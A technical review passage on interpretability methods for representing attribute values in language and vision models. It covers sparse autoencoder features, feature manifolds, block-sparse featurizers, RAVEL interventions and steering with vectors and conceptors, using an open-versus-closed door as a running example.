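The one-dimensional result gives a reason to expect pairs, but it does not predict them for every attribute. Real activations vary in thousands of dimensions, and the theory ignores the encoder, which in a real SAE may be unable to calculate the best strengths. TopK SAEs also limit the number of active features instead of penalising the sum of their strengths.

### Opposites that share a topic

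An attribute's two values often have a topic in common, in which case an SAE may not learn an axis at all. In our earlier example, an open door was *a + b* and a closed door was *a − b*, where *a* stands for the door and has length 3, and *b* stands for its position and has length 1. An SAE could represent doors in two ways:

- one feature for "door", plus a signed feature or an opposite pair for the position. Each door then needs two active features, with a total strength of 3 + 1 = 4
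- one feature for "open door" and one for "closed door". Each door then needs one active feature, with a strength of √10, or about 3.2

The second code is sparser by either measure, so a method that rewards sparsity should favor it. The two features have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they are far from opposite, and neither represents position separately from doors. Allowing negative strengths doesn't change the comparison. AbsTopK can merge "male" and "female" into one feature if they are opposites relative to the bias, but it can't merge two vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

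Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion about general and specific features. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is active, an optimal dictionary replaces the two features with mutually exclusive ones, such as "labrador" and "any other dog". A separate "position" feature that is active only when "door" is active would be unstable for the same reason. The first code could still be better in a small dictionary if doors, windows and boxes all used the same vector *b*, because a separate feature for every combination of object and position would take many entries.

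In SAEs that learn the second code, the opposite of a feature is another feature with a similar direction. To find the opposite of "open door", a researcher should look among that feature's neighbours rather than at its negative side.

### Is one signed feature easier to interpret?

Zhu and colleagues claim that AbsTopK also makes features easier to interpret. Their main evidence is a feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in pairs of sentences that differed only in that word. But the feature might respond to those two words rather than to gender. Other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", would help rule this out. A single example also can't show how often features behave this way. Zhu and colleagues avoided the usual automated score, which measures how well a written description predicts a feature's activations, because earlier work had questioned its reliability.

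Some signed features may also be harder to interpret. AbsTopK is trained for accurate reconstruction with few active features, which doesn't require the two sides of a feature to be related. If a network represented Hebrew text along *d* and baseball along −*d*, one signed feature could cover both, whereas an ordinary SAE would use two features, each with a clear meaning.

Even when the two sides are related, the negative side may have more than one meaning. Zhu and colleagues write that the sign can encode a concept's presence and "its negation or semantic opposition". A negative strength for "open" could mean that a door is closed, that it is in any position other than open, or that an open door would be out of place in the text. A strength of zero can also mean different things: that the attribute is neutral, that it is missing, or that its score was not among the *k* largest.

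To test the claim directly, researchers could collect separate descriptions of each feature's strongest positive and strongest negative examples, without telling the describers that the two sets belong together. A judge could then count how many pairs of descriptions give opposite values of one attribute, and compare that count with the count for random pairs. Researchers could test the features that pass on minimal pairs and neutral texts, to see whether a feature's strength changes with the attribute's value in new sentences.

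### From a shovel to a yellow shovel

Instead of interpreting features one at a time, a researcher could compare the whole set of active features before and after a change in meaning. If features work like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns or noun phrases, each of which they extended with up to five compatible adjectives. They placed the phrases in the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the active features at the noun itself. Their main measure is the loss rate:

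loss rate = (features active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel") / (features active for "shovel")

If features behaved like a list of properties, adding an adjective to a noun would switch off almost none of the noun's features. In eight models with between about 100 million and 27 billion parameters, it typically switched off between 20% and 60% of them. For example, many of the features that were active for "shovel" switched off when the shovel was described as yellow, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share increased as Bolik and colleagues added adjectives, though the first adjective usually had the largest effect, and it tended to be higher in later layers.

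SAEs can behave like a list in principle. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known vectors together. If the SAE was large enough, the features active when two vectors appeared together closely matched the combined set of features active for each vector alone. Real activations must therefore differ from these artificial ones in some way.

Features may be lost partly because their information has moved or faded. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. Around 80% of these had a score near zero at the noun, so the adjective had removed the evidence for them without producing evidence against them. In Mistral 7B, almost all had clearly negative scores. Features can therefore drop out of the active set through different changes in the model.

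Other explanations account for only some of the loss. Features aren't exactly perpendicular, so adding one can disturb another. When Bolik and colleagues added random feature directions to an activation, many features switched off, but the losses followed a different pattern across layers than with real adjectives. A specific feature might also replace a general one, as "labrador" replaces "dog", but SAEs designed to reduce this problem had similar loss rates. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features active, so each new one has to displace another.

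These results make it harder to infer a state from a change in the active features. Suppose that 40 of the 100 features active for "open door" switch off for "closed door". If 40 features also switch off when a red door becomes blue, the count is not evidence that the SAE represents position. Bolik and colleagues' loss rates show that a baseline is necessary, but they are not the right baseline for this case because they come from adding adjectives, not from swapping opposite values. A feature for "open" should also switch off consistently when different doors close, and stay on when their colour changes.

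The loss rates also show how broad the definition of an encoded absence is. *What is Missing?* extends it from neurons to any direction in activation space, so every shovel feature whose score falls when "yellow" is added to the text counts as encoding the absence of "yellow" in that sentence. This description is useful only if "yellow" also lowers the feature's score in many other contexts.

Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets of active features with human judgements. Words from the same category, such as birds, shared more features, but this overlap recovered human categories no better overall than the original activations did. Within a category, the overlap was almost unrelated to people's judgements of how typical each member is, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Feature overlap is therefore a poor measure of how similar people find two meanings.

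### Neurons with a description for each sign

In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so unlike a ReLU neuron's, it can be negative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* therefore treats positive and negative activations separately. The label L23/N8079−, for example, refers to negative activations of neuron 8079 in layer 23. Its neuron descriptions come from earlier work by Choi and colleagues (2024), who had a language model write 20 candidates and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

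The researchers used these labels to trace how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Of these 23 neurons, 13 contributed through negative activations, so looking only for the highest activations would have missed more than half of them.

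The sign of a neuron's activation therefore does not show whether a concept is present or absent. For example, the description of L23/N8079− refers to the word "is" in text about state capitals, so a negative activation marks the presence of something. Multiplying this activation by factors between 0 and 2 was also enough to switch the model's top answer between the capital and the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals.

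Groups of neurons can also represent a value separately from its topic. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. There are many US states and none is the opposite of another, so the result doesn't show how neurons represent a pair such as open and closed.

Neurons for a scale that two antonyms share, such as size, are more relevant to that question. Describing such a neuron's positive and negative activations separately can help check whether it also represents the value on that scale. If "big" and "small" shift its activation equally in the same direction, it detects only that the text is about size. If they shift it in opposite directions from its level in neutral texts, it works like the signed feature that AbsTopK is meant to find.

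## Sparse features for attributes with many values

One signed feature, or a pair of opposite features, can represent an attribute with two poles. Attributes with many values, such as the country a city is in, the colour of a car or the number of characters in a line of text, need more features. Sparse dictionaries often represent such an attribute with several features that each cover a small range of its values, so a researcher has to read them together to find the value.

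### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, which vary in length, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits. In texts wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

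Gurnee and colleagues looked for the character count in the 10 million features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. They averaged each feature's strength at every count and found ten features whose strength rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the counts get larger, and two features are active for most counts.

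To see how these two features can represent a count of 50, suppose each feature's strength is 1 in the middle of its range and falls linearly to 0 at the edges.

| Count | Feature for 35–55 | Feature for 45–65 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5 |

A strength of 0.5 on the first feature fits a count of 40 or 50, and the same strength on the second fits 50 or 60, so only 50 fits both. Between 45 and 55, the count is the average of the two features' midpoints, weighted by their strengths: (0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 55) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 50. If something unrelated to the count halved both strengths, this average would still be 50, but an estimate from either feature alone would change.

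### The curve behind the features

The ten features approximate a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. Each feature's direction points to a place near this curve, and mixtures of two or three neighbouring features approximate the points in between. Together, the ten features reproduce the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

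A linear probe can also predict the count along one direction, with an *R²* of 0.985, although no single feature in the dictionary provides it. The probe's success does not mean that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The curve is useful to the model because it has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two tokens by taking a dot product of vectors computed from them. Suppose that the model represented a count *i* and a width *k* as points on a circle, at angles *iδ* and *kδ*. If a head rotates the count by a further angle *εδ*, the dot product is

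cos((*k* − *i* − *ε*)*δ*)

The dot product is highest when *k* − *i* = *ε*, meaning exactly *ε* characters remain. If the count and the width were instead represented as points on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to *i* × *k*, so it would grow with both numbers and have no peak near the end of the line of text.

The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate it in this way. One head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so that head alone cannot distinguish the two counts. Other heads peak at different distances, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances that matter. A single count feature is ambiguous in the same way, and combining several features likewise resolves the ambiguity.

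Changing the count inside the model confirmed that it uses this information. Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and, within the six dimensions, replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions greatly impaired the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation between features and counts. However, every line has a character count, whereas a text may contain no door.

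### Why dictionaries divide a range

Training rewards an SAE for dividing a curve among many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that extra features slightly reduced the training loss. We can calculate the part of this reduction that comes from the penalty on total feature strength. If *n* features point in evenly spaced directions, reconstructing a point on the unit circle halfway between two neighboring features takes a total strength of 1/cos(180°/*n*). That is 1.41 for four features, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen, so each doubling lowers the penalty by less than the last. Michaud and colleagues warn that an SAE may use features this way instead of learning rarer concepts.

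In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of division in Llama 3.1 8B. When the attribute was the calendar year, most of their SAEs learned some features that were active for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. To identify 1987, one would need to know both that it ends in 7 and that it falls in the 1980s. For days of the week, different features responded to different days.

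In principle, SAEs could use a more compact code. If a curve lies in three dimensions, three features could span them and be active together for every value, with only their strengths changing. Bhalla and colleagues tested for this by selecting the most useful features for each attribute one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of selected features exceeded the number of dimensions the attribute occupied, because the SAEs had spread each attribute over many partly redundant features.

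The dictionary also does not record which features belong to the same attribute. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues set *sᵢ* to +1 when feature *i* is active and −1 when it is not, and fitted the model

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* + Σ *hᵢsᵢ*)

Here *hᵢ* accounts for how often feature *i* is active. The coupling *Jᵢⱼ* is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, as features for different days might. Strong couplings of either sign suggest a shared attribute. In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings recovered the groups, while the cosine similarities between feature directions did not. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping unreliable when features respond to several attributes at once.

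### A feature as a space of values

These results raise the question of whether "feature" should mean a single direction at all. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. The definition covers several cases:

- a single-valued feature, such as the Eiffel Tower, which can only be present or absent
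- a hierarchical feature, such as animal species, with distances measured along a tree
- a continuous feature, such as the year or the date, whose values form a line or a circle

For dates, the distance between days *x* and *y* is the smaller of |*x* − *y*| and 365 − |*x* − *y*|, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. A door's position also fits the definition, either as two separate values or as a range of angles.

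Modell and colleagues then write an activation as a sum over the features present in the input:

*h* = Σ *ρ_f v_f*

The nonnegative number *ρ_f* gives the presence of feature *f*, and the direction of the unit vector *v_f* gives its value. In our earlier example, an open door was *a + b* and a closed door was *a − b*. Both vectors have length √10, so they represent the same presence, but they point in different directions, so they represent different values. Without a door, the length is 0 and there is no direction. A standard SAE feature has only one direction, so by this definition it can represent only one value.

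The theory also explains how distances between values could appear in a model. Modell and colleagues assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity between the directions of nearby values depends only on the distance between those values. They prove that the length of a path along the curve of directions is then proportional to the length of the matching path through the values. The straight-line distance between two points on the curve need not be proportional to the distance between their values, because the curve may bend.

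In GPT-2 small, the order of twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order. Colours and dates formed loops in an OpenAI text-embedding model. This supports the theory for attributes with an obvious order, but Modell and colleagues chose the distances in advance and removed some colour names, including pale and very bright ones. The results do not show how to discover the values of an unfamiliar attribute.

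### A block for each concept

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, which apply this idea to dictionary learning. Each dictionary entry is a block of *b* directions that together span a small subspace, rather than a single direction.

In the simplest version, the encoder computes one number, positive or negative, for each axis of each block. It treats each block's numbers as a vector, keeps the *k* blocks with the longest vectors and sets the others to zero. A vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its position within the block indicates the concept's value. A block spanned by our door vectors *a* and *b* would give (3, 1) for an open door, (3, −1) for a closed one, (3, 0) for a half-open one and (0, 0) for no door. The lengths are 3.2, 3.2, 3 and 0, and the four positions all differ, so one block can distinguish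 all four cases. Rotating the axes within a block leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. Fel and colleagues choose them afterwards by finding the directions of greatest variation.

The first test used artificial activations made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. On average, the best-matching block recovered 93–97% of the variation in a shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The test favours blocks because the data exactly fit the assumption behind them.

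The evidence from real networks is less direct. In the image model DINOv3, describing the activations took fewer bits with blocks than with single directions. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to list which entries are active. Choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 for choosing 30 of 3,000 separate directions. The description also has to include the numbers inside each block and the reconstruction error, and the total was shortest with two to four dimensions per block. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block effectively used about three.

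They also studied a well-known group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curved lines. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, as do the matching SAE features. A single block responded to all orientations, and its position tracked the angle. Part of the position repeated every 180 degrees, so the whole position is needed to distinguish a curve from the same curve turned upside down.

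The position means different things in different blocks. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes a block for arches in which the position shows whether an image patch contains the bottom or the top of an arch. This value describes the patch's content, not the state of the arch. A direct test for states would compare photographs of the same door open and closed. If a block represents the door's state, it should be active in both photographs, at different positions.

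Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the method independently at Columbia University. On 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved, blocks scored 0.77 for recovery, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary SAE. Grouping the SAE's features after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. When some concepts tended to occur together, the best score for grouping fell to 0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

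Blocks did not always match concepts one to one. Some curved features split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features, and up to three straight features shared one block. One inactive block therefore does not establish that a split concept is absent, and the position in a shared block mixes the values of several concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram proposed a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. On real image models, they found that most features were still split among several blocks.

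All of this evidence comes from artificial data and image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied directly, so the method does not yet solve the problem of detecting the states of objects in stories.

### Changing a city's country

The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a thing from its other attributes in a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark's questions about cities. A model completes "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France", and the same sentence about Tokyo with "Japan". The experimenter copies part of the model's internal state from the Tokyo prompt into the Paris prompt. The model should then answer "Japan" for Paris, but its answers about Paris's language and continent should not change.

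Copying features from one prompt to the other tests whether they encode the attribute's value rather than only the topic. A feature that is equally active whenever a text is about countries has the same strength in both prompts, so copying it changes nothing. Only features whose strength differs between the Paris and Tokyo prompts can change the answer.

A procedure chooses the features by learning a mask that marks each SAE feature as copied or not, searching for the smallest set that produces the desired change. Hoang and colleagues applied it to three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. It selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 features, or between 4% and 20% of each dictionary. These sets work for many cities and countries at once, but they are far from a single "country" feature with a readable value.

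Hoang and colleagues call these features value-like because they relate to fixed facts, and contrast them with pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. In one of their tasks, the prompt contains a sequence of random words and then repeats part of it, and the model must produce the word that came next the first time. A pointer-like feature might help the model copy that word without representing the word itself.

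They selected features that were active in at least 90% of the examples of such a task. Some were essential. In one SAE, removing nine of them reduced accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. The features selected for countries included none of the pointer-like ones.

Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. If a feature stood for one value, removing it should change the scores in roughly the same direction each time. The table combines the results for the three SAEs and leaves out features with too few measurable effects. Some pointer-like features count more than once because they appeared in several tasks.

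| Effect of removing the feature | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Variation within a few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19%) |
| Other patterns, such as opposite directions | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Diffuse or no clear pattern | 233 (97%) | 8,549 (80%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Value-like features had structured effects more often, but almost none had a consistent effect. Removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another, depending on what kind of word fits the sentence. A feature can therefore help determine a value without having a fixed effect on the output.

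The contrast between the two groups depends partly on how Hoang and colleagues selected them. A feature that is active in nearly every copying prompt, whatever the answer, cannot identify the answer just by being active, so we would expect its effects to vary. Hoang and colleagues found the value-like features differently, by searching for changes to a particular fact. The experiment also covers only one small model and one layer, so the percentages may not apply to other models or layers.

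### What activation strength measures

The character-count feature for 35–55 is strongest near the middle of that range and inactive at a count of 100. Its strength therefore measures how close the count is to a particular value, not how large the count is. This means researchers can be wrong when they treat a feature's strength as the degree to which a concept is present, as they often do.

The length of a whole group or block of features has no fixed meaning either. Modell and colleagues use it to indicate whether a concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it as the model's confidence in its estimate of the count, and the position on the curve as the estimate itself. Fel and colleagues found a block in DINOv3 whose length followed the brightness of sunlight on twelve computer-generated objects as the researchers moved the sun. A researcher who used that length only to detect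 presence would miss the information about brightness.

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, tested strength more directly with an SAE trained on the image model CLIP. They compared a feature's strength in a picture with CLIP's score for how well the concept's name matches that picture. Across six datasets, the correlation was 0.71 and the rank correlation 0.65. They concluded that strength reliably reflects the presence of a concept.

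This is reasonable evidence that an attribute is present, but weak evidence of its degree. Both numbers come from CLIP, so they can share its errors, and a name can match a picture well even when the attribute's degree is low. For example, some of the SAE's features are specific to states, such as aircraft "landing" and "flying", but a higher match for "flying" could mean that the picture of the aircraft is clearer rather than that the aircraft is higher in the air.

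A detector with no information about degree could also produce a correlation this high. Suppose that half of the pictures contain a concept, and that their average match score is two standard deviations higher than the average for the rest. A detector that outputs 1 for every picture with the concept and 0 for every other picture would then have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the score. Calculating the correlation only among pictures that contain the concept would remove this effect.

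Choi and Lim average a feature's strength over all the patches of a picture, so a large object can score higher than a small one in the same state. For example, a strength of 1 in a quarter of the patches and 0 in the rest gives the same average as a strength of 0.25 in all of them.

Controlled series of pictures could distinguish between these explanations. For example, researchers could measure the strength of a feature labeled "open door" in a single patch as the door opens, and again as a picture of a half-open door gets blurrier.

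| What strength measures | As the door opens | As the half-open door gets blurrier |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a door | constant | constant until the door is unrecognisable |
| How far the door is open | rises steadily | roughly constant |
| Closeness to half-open | rises, then falls | roughly constant |
| Confidence that the door is open | rises, then levels off | falls |

A real feature may combine several of these. Repeating the first series at different levels of blur would show whether the feature's strength drops because the door has moved or because the picture is less clear.

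## Steering: can a vector set the value as well as the topic?

A probe or an SAE feature can track a value that the model never uses. Steering tests whether the model uses it. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model describe a closed door as open, then later layers respond to something along that direction in a way that changes the value the model expresses. But the test depends on how researchers score the output. A score that counts any change would also count a model that only writes more about doors, or one that starts describing open doors as closed.

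### Three outcomes

In the door example, an open door is *a + b*, a closed door is *a − b* and a text without a door is 0. Suppose that a researcher starts with the activation for a closed door and adds one of three vectors:

- the door-versus-no-door vector *a* gives 2*a − b*, a stronger door signal with the position still closed
- the open-versus-closed vector 2*b* gives *a + b*, an open door
- the open-versus-no-door vector *a + b* gives 2*a*, a stronger door signal with the position halfway

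In a real network, a vector can also push the value the wrong way. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher has to score the topic and the value separately, and test both adding and subtracting the vector.

| Outcome | Adding an "open door" vector | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| More talk of the topic | more doors, open or closed | fewer doors |
| Shift to the chosen value | more doors described as open | more doors described as closed |
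| Shift to the opposite value | more doors described as closed | more doors described as open |

Many evaluations can detect only the outcome in the top row. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling a model's output on up to 500 concepts. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it contained the concept, and was told to consider only whether the concept was present. By that standard, "the door is not open" could score as well for "open door" as "the door is open". The training examples had the same limitation, because each pair contrasted a response that included the concept with one that never mentioned it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a method controls the topic, but no evidence that it controls a value.

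### Positive minus negative

Sentiment is convenient for testing whether steering can set a value, because classifiers can score how positive or negative a text is. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B positive and negative prompts. They steered the model with the positive-minus-negative vector, the reverse of that vector, and a conceptor, which is a filter they fitted to both positive and negative texts. The table shows how often the steered response expressed the prompt's sentiment more strongly than the unsteered response did.

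| Intervention | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Adding negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor fitted to both poles | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The 0.16 is closer to a success for our question, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues count it as a failure because they wanted to strengthen whichever sentiment the prompt already had. Adding the positive-minus-negative vector made the response more negative for 16% of the negative prompts, while reversing the vector did so for 72%. The pattern is reversed for the positive prompts. We would expect these results from a vector that sets the value regardless of the prompt.

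The conceptor's result of 0.48 for negative prompts is no evidence that it strengthened negative sentiment, because a random change to the text would also make it more negative about half of the time. The sample is probably small, too, since the paper's smaller test set has 25 prompts for each pole and all but one of the figures in the table are multiples of 1/25.

### How a conceptor works

A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies an activation, keeping some directions and weakening others. Its formula is

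*C* = *R*(*R* + *λI*)⁻¹

Here *R* is the average of *xx*ᵀ over the activations *x* in the training examples, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a positive constant. The conceptor multiplies the activation's component along each main axis of *R* by *r*/(*r* + *λ*), where *r* is the average squared size of the training activations along that axis. This factor, called the gain, is close to 1 where the training activations are large and close to 0 where they are small.

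Suppose an open door is represented as (3, 1) and a closed one as (3, −1), where the first number is the position along the door axis and the second is the position along the position axis. For equal numbers of each, the average squared size is 9 along the door axis, 1 along the position axis and 0 in every other direction. With *λ* = 1, the gains are 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so the filter turns the two activations into (2.7, 0.5) and (2.7, −0.5). Every gain is below 1, so to strengthen the concept, a researcher multiplies the filtered activation by another number. Multiplying by 2 gives (5.4, 1) and (5.4, −1), which strengthens the door signal without changing whether each door is open or closed.

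The conceptor can't set the value because its formula doesn't use the labels. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues pool the examples of both poles before they compute *R*, so swapping the labels "open" and "closed" leaves *R* unchanged, whereas it would reverse a vector.

Conceptors also have a version of logical NOT, *I* − *C*, but it doesn't produce the opposite value either. It removes whatever the conceptor would keep, which for doors includes both the topic and the position. In one experiment, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues combined a conceptor for abortion with the negation of one for LGBTQ rights. The combination selected a topic but didn't select a side in either debate. In multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the answer only about abortion rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and that of the answer only about LGBTQ rights fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

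### The sentiment conceptor and the political one

One of the paper's examples shows that "more sentiment" can mean something very different from "more positive". When the researchers asked Gemma whether people should value sentiment or logic more, it produced an argument for logic without steering and for sentiment with the sentiment conceptor. Steering moved the response towards the topic of feelings, which is the outcome in the top row of our table.

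A test on political leaning separates topic from value more clearly. Each multiple-choice question had one left-leaning answer, one right-leaning answer and two neutral answers. With the instruction "You are a republican", the unsteered model chose the left-leaning answer 50.3% of the time and the right-leaning answer 44.0% of the time. The conceptor raised these figures to 54.0% and 46.0%, and the model stopped choosing neutral answers. Both values became more common, as we would expect from a filter that strengthens the topic.

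Without that instruction, the same kind of filter raised the share of left-leaning answers from 70% to 84% and lowered the share of right-leaning answers from about 22% to 16%. The conceptor probably amplified the model's existing lean. A method that doesn't choose a value can therefore still shift the balance between values, and a researcher who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the conceptor represents "left-leaning".

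On a larger set of 500 prompts, the sentiment conceptor strengthened the prompt's own sentiment 68% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 56% for two vector methods. The conceptor figures for political leaning and depressive language were only 53% and 54%. One vector method added the average activation over both poles. The other added this average minus the average for random sentences, which makes it a presence comparison. Neither used the positive-minus-negative vector. The result suggests that a filter is better than a presence vector at strengthening a sentiment that is already there, but doesn't show that it is better at setting one.

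### Two papers with opposite vocabularies

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues published a follow-up later in 2026, *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, which uses "unipolar" and "bipolar" differently from their May paper. The May paper calls the positive-minus-negative vector unipolar because adding it favours one pole, while the follow-up calls the same comparison bipolar because it involves two poles.

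| Comparison | May 2026 paper | November 2026 follow-up | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | unipolar | bipolar | values |
| Positive minus neutral | not used | unipolar | presence |
| Both poles minus neutral | bipolar | unipolar | presence |

Both papers call a conceptor bipolar when its training examples come from the two opposite poles, but a reader who takes the labels at face value could easily conclude that the papers contradict each other.

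### The three parts of a conceptor

The follow-up explains what pooling the two poles adds to the filter. It first subtracts the overall average from every activation, which removes whatever the two poles share. The conceptor is then exactly the sum of three parts:

- the average pole filter, which is the average of two conceptors, each fitted to one pole around that pole's own mean
- the mean-separation part, which comes from the distance between the two means
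- the covariance-shape part, which comes from differences in how the examples of each pole vary

The mean-separation part contains the information about which pole an example belongs to. It keeps the single direction (*R_w* + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ₊* − *μ₋*), where *R_w* is the average variation within the poles. Sadeghi and Becker used the same formula to compare directions for probing and steering, but this filter contains the direction multiplied by itself, so the direction's sign is lost.

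The covariance-shape part exists because the average of two filters differs from a single filter built from their average covariance. Suppose that along some axis, positive texts have a variance of 3, negative texts have no variance, and *λ* = 1. The two filters have gains of 0.75 and 0, which average 0.375. A filter built from the average variance, 1.5, has a gain of 0.6. The covariance-shape part is the difference, 0.225. In the door example, all open doors are identical and so are all closed ones, so only the mean-separation part remains.

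Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether these two parts help a filter preserve the difference between two poles on a new topic. Across five models, leaving out either or both parts increased the error in all 270 comparisons. But each part also increases the filter's total gain, or how much it lets through. When the researchers scaled all the filters to the same total gain, the complete filter had the lower error in only 137 of the 270 comparisons.

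The simplest part, mean separation, identified the value best. In 25 of 30 settings, a classifier that used only this part predicted the pole of new sentences better than one that used the conceptor's 20 strongest directions, and it tied in two others. The extra directions preserve more of each activation, but much of that may be topic or wording.

### Opposite values or presence and absence

The follow-up's main experiment on steering compares two sets of training examples. One conceptor learns from opposite values, such as positive and negative sentences, and the other from presence and absence, such as positive and neutral sentences. The researchers then amplify each new activation *h* according to

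*h* + *tC*(*h* − *c*)

where *c* is the midpoint of the training examples and *t* sets the strength. This moves an activation further from the midpoint, on whichever side it already lies.

The door example shows why the training examples matter. If they are open and closed doors, the midpoint is *a*. Doubling the distance from it turns an open door into *a* + 2*b* and a closed one into *a* − 2*b*, so both positions become more pronounced. If the training examples are open doors and texts without doors, the midpoint is (*a + b*)/2 and the filter keeps only the direction *a + b*. Along this direction, an open door scores 10, a closed door 8 and the midpoint 5, so both doors lie on the "open" side. Doubling their distance from the midpoint along this direction turns the open door into 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* and moves the closed one towards open, to 1.3*a* − 0.7*b*.

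Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found much the same pattern for sentiment, political stance and depressive language. They measured it with a fixed linear classifier that scored how strongly an activation expressed its own pole. They tested 30 conditions, combining five models, three concepts and two kinds of neutral reference. The table shows the average change in standardised scores.

| Method and training examples | Target pole | Opposite pole | Conditions in which both rose |
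|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor, opposite values | +0.030 | +0.032 | 30 |
| Conceptor, presence and absence | +0.018 | −0.008 | 7 |
| Adding a vector, opposite values | +0.294 | −0.294 | 0 |
| Adding a vector, presence and absence | +0.055 | −0.055 | 0 |

The conceptors in the table keep 20 directions. Fitting to opposite values strengthened both poles far more consistently, but the gains were small and any increase counted as a success. The 30 conditions are not independent, because the conceptors for opposite values were the same under both neutral references.

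The two rows for adding a vector have to be symmetrical, because adding the same vector to every activation changes a linear score by the same amount each time. The size of the change is more relevant to setting a value. With steps of the same length, the vector from opposite values moved the sentiment or stance score more than five times as far as the vector from presence and absence, which favours using opposite values to build the vector.

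Including negative sentences in the training data isn't enough by itself. The researchers derived a direction by contrasting pooled positive and negative sentences with neutral ones. Amplifying along that direction strengthened both poles in none of the 30 conditions. In 119 of 120 fits, the averages for both poles lay on the same side of the midpoint, like the open and closed doors above.

Amplifying a single direction, the line between the positive and negative averages, also strengthened both poles in all 30 conditions, so this doesn't require 20 directions either. The gains were more than four times as large as the conceptor's. But the single direction was less reliable on individual groups of test topics, where both poles rose in 76 of 120 evaluations, compared with 112 for the conceptor.

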